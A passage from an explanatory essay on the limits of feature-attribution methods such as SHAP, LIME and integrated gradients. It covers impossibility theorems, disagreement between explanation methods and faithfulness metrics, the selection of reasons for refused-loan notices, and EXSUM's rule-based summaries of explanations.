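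This is a worst-case guarantee, however. It shows that a reader will go wrong on some networks, not that the networks people actually train are like that. If most lending networks gave higher scores for more savings, a reader who took a positive attribution to mean that more savings would raise the score would usually be right. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen many explanation methods fail in practice, so the theorem is hard to dismiss as a curiosity. How badly a method does will still depend on the network and the question.

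### Asking the network directly

The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the network on the inputs that would answer it. To find out whether another thousand dollars would help, you can run the network with savings of 3. To tell A, C and D apart, you can delete "brilliant" and look at the output. They report that this approach can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods.

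Some questions need more than one run, such as how often the label would survive if the rest of the application varied at random. By a standard bound, estimating such a share to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, takes

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, n is about 18,400. Because n is proportional to 1/ε², halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. This sounds expensive, but LIME and SHAP also run the network thousands of times for each input.

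Direct questions also have limits. The researcher still has to choose which changes count, and unnatural changes cause the same problems as in deletion tests. Random queries can miss a rare exception. Someone also has to think of the question, and a developer who doesn't know that the website attaches a tag won't ask what happens without it. An attribution of (0, 0, 1) for network B would draw attention to the tag, so attributions may be more useful for suggesting questions than for answering them.

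The theorems also don't apply to some uses of attributions. If an auditor knows that a network is a weighted sum, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, and the weights predict the output for every input. The scores of ½ then describe C completely, but nobody could know from the attribution that the network was C.

The gradient can also safely answer questions about very small changes to the input, because it measures exactly how the output responds to them. It is (½, ½, 0) for C and (0, 0, 0) for A. Removing both words from A would still change the output, so A's zeros don't mean that the words never matter.

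The theorems apply only to explanations that are both complete and linear. That isn't evidence that other explanations do better in general, though some do better on particular questions. For example, {a} is a sufficient reason for A but not for C or D, because a sufficient reason depends on what happens when the other features change.

### When methods disagree about one decision

People often compute several explanations of the same decision and hope that they match. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

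Almost none of them minded if the raw scores differed, since methods use different scales. They worried when explanations disagreed about which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against the decision. One described two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan's denial.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share they also rank in the same position. If one method scores the review's features (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and another scores them (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), the feature agreement for k = 2 is 1 and the rank agreement is 0.

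One study compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant to predict the risk category that COMPAS assigned. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

These measures need the same care as measures of agreement with people. Two random sets of five of the seven COMPAS features would overlap by 71% on average, so high feature agreement on that data means little. On the news articles, 11 words are about a quarter of the text, so two random rankings would put the same word in a given position only about 2% of the time, and a rank agreement of 0.1 is poor but better than chance. Krishna and colleagues also found somewhat less disagreement when they gave credit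 for near misses.

For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of a photograph, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of the disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different quantities. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For example, if a network computes 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the input is (1, 10), the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input is (0.5, 1), which ranks the second higher, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same scores. Both rankings are correct. The gradient measures each feature's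 effect per unit, while the other two methods measure its contribution to this output, so the choice between them depends on which quantity the user wants to know.

Agreement between explanation methods also proves little. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on A, C and D, but neither shows what happens without "brilliant".

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of training, so that a developer can control how much the methods differ. It takes no position on which explanation is right. In the running example, such training would favour C over A, because the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all coincide on C. The methods would then agree because the developer had chosen a simpler network. That may be a good thing, but it wouldn't settle which explanation of A to believe.

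### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed five pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. The pairs explained decisions by the COMPAS network and were picked because they disagreed strongly. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either. They chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time when each was an option.

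About a third of the reasons people gave for preferring one explanation over another concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32% of cases, people preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition. One objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". That person may have been right to doubt an odd result, but may equally have discarded the explanation that would have revealed a fault.

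Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, and 12 of the 25 participants had also taken part in the interviews, but practice elsewhere is probably not much more systematic.

### When the tests of faithfulness disagree too

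The two people who wanted to measure faithfulness would have had to choose a measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the order in which another ranks the same two explanations. Their proof is a single example with four features, all present in the input and all absent from the baseline. The network's output is 20 on the full input. (Dividing everything by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities without changing any ranking.)

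The program compares three explanations, K, L and M. It uses the two features with the highest scores as the rationale for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and deletes one feature at a time for infidelity.

| Explanation | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
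| L: (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| M: (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. K comes first on infidelity because deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by exactly 12, 3, 2 and 1. But K's top two features, 1 and 2, give an output of only 1 by themselves, whereas L's pair gives 7. M comes first on comprehensiveness for the same reason that K does badly on sufficiency: removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2, so the output falls from 20 to 1.

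This network is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The example can't show how often such reversals happen, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, an earlier comparison of metrics on tabular data, found that existing metrics also disagreed in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the reversals to three choices behind every test of this type. The designer chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the network would favour the explanation, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing tests in these terms. Comprehensiveness, for instance, compares the input with one version that lacks the rationale, and counts a fall in the output as favourable. A related test for images also counts a fall in the output as favourable, but it deletes more and more regions in order of their scores and averages the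 results.

They argue that the tests differ because this kind of explanation has no definite meaning. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) could be a set of predictions about the effect of deleting each feature, a ranking, or just a way of picking out two features. A rationale could mean that its features are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Until someone settles what the explanation means, there is no fact about whether it is accurate, so better measurement won't resolve the disagreement.

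This account is convincing for the eight tests, but it makes the field look more united than it is. The framework only admits tests that compare a fixed network's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and any test of whether the explanation matches the network's internal steps. Someone who thinks an explanation must be part of the computation won't be satisfied by any of the eight, because in their view all of them check the explanation's accuracy about the wrong thing.

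### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

If an explanation's purpose determines what it should claim, the right claim should be easy to identify for credit notices, because the law describes their purpose in some detail. Shanklin and colleagues examined the Wells Fargo procedure with this in mind. The reasons in a notice must be accurate, but the official interpretation of the American regulation doesn't require the creditor to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, or to select reasons by any particular method.

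The procedure works with the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability of default p, so a higher value means a higher predicted risk. It names the groups of entries with the largest Shapley values, measured relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a given length, this selects the notice that scores best on a particular test of faithfulness. Anyone who uses the procedure therefore accepts the choices behind that test, two of which Shanklin and colleagues examine closely.

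The reference applicant is the easier one. The procedure allows several references, but its published example uses an applicant at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every entry. Suppose an applicant has five years of credit history, the typical length for people who were only just approved, while the 75th percentile is 15 years. The notice may then list the short history, even though people with the same history got loans. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where it fell short. One of the regulation's examples also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

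Factors that act together are harder to handle. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each joint factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

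Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit. The two examples correspond to networks D and A, but here the difference costs somebody money. With the same shares of 2 each, an applicant who corrects one of two factors might remove the whole penalty of 4, as in D, half of it, as in C, or none of it, as in A.

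Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking should justify why dividing up responsibility matters more here than pointing the applicant to the most useful correction. They don't offer a rule to replace the ranking. A lender could also follow Bilodeau and colleagues' suggestion by running the network on all 16 combinations of corrected and uncorrected entries for the four factors. This would show which corrections, alone or together, would have led to approval.

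### From one explanation to a pattern

People usually read a few explanations of single decisions to learn something more general about a network, such as whether a classifier recognizes praise. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) compares this to the mistake of judging a classifier's accuracy from one correct answer.

Their example is a sentence about a film with a shaky plot but a memorable script. A RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled it positive, and SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37 and "for" −0.02. It is tempting to conclude that the network gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores filler words. To check this, Zhou and colleagues state the pattern as a rule, which consists of a condition on words and a range in which their scores should fall. They then measure three things:

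- Coverage is the share of all words that meet the condition.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores really fall in the range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word would fall in the range. It penalises rules that are right only because they predict so little.

The rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" score at least 0.48 covers 1.6% of words and is correct for 3.1% of them. For the rule to be correct about 90% of the time, the range has to widen to between −0.01 and 1, which lowers the rule's sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. The impression behind the rule had some basis, since only 0.2% of words in general score above 0.48 and strongly positive words are about 15 times more likely to do so. The belief about filler words was more accurate but still unreliable, because only 64% of them scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

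Reading more explanations helps less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues simulated someone who inspects 1, 10 or 30 sentences and writes rules from them, then tested the rules on 1,910 other sentences. With ten sentences, only one rule, about filler words, was right more than 80% of the time. Rules based on a belief about how the classifier ought to work, such as that more positive words get higher scores, did particularly badly. Recording a separate range for every word worked better, but after 30 sentences this took more than 500 rules, which covered less than 60% of the text and gave quite different ranges for similar words.

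With 300 sentences and a program to adjust the ranges, Zhou and colleagues covered every word with nine rules in about three hours. On new sentences, the rules were right 89.4% of the time, but their sharpness was only 26.2%, so a randomly chosen score would have fallen in the predicted range about 74% of the time. The researchers call the result a crude understanding, which seems fair, though it revealed things that casual reading would have missed, such as that the classifier treats negative adjectives much more consistently than positive words.

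They found that filler words tended to get slightly positive scores, apparently because SHAP computes scores by hiding words, and the classifier responds more negatively to ungrammatical sentences. The pattern is real, but it reflects the explanation method as much as the network, and it may tell us little about how the classifier treats sentences that people actually write.

Validity measures whether a rule predicts the scores, not whether the scores are faithful to the network. If a method gave every word a score of zero, the single rule "every score is zero" would have perfect coverage and validity. The rule would also have perfect sharpness, because the full definition excludes a word's actual score from the range used to calculate the penalty. Zhou and colleagues recognise that such an explanation would be easy to understand and completely wrong, so their measures are only useful for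 a method that has already passed some test of faithfulness.

If the method is faithful, explaining more decisions can supply what one explanation leaves out. On a review whose only word of praise is "brilliant", integrated gradients and Shapley values give that word a score of 1 for network A, ½ for C and 0 for D. Comparing this explanation with the one for the full review could distinguish the three networks. But these scores are also the networks' outputs on the shorter review, so running the networks on it would have been enough to distinguish them.
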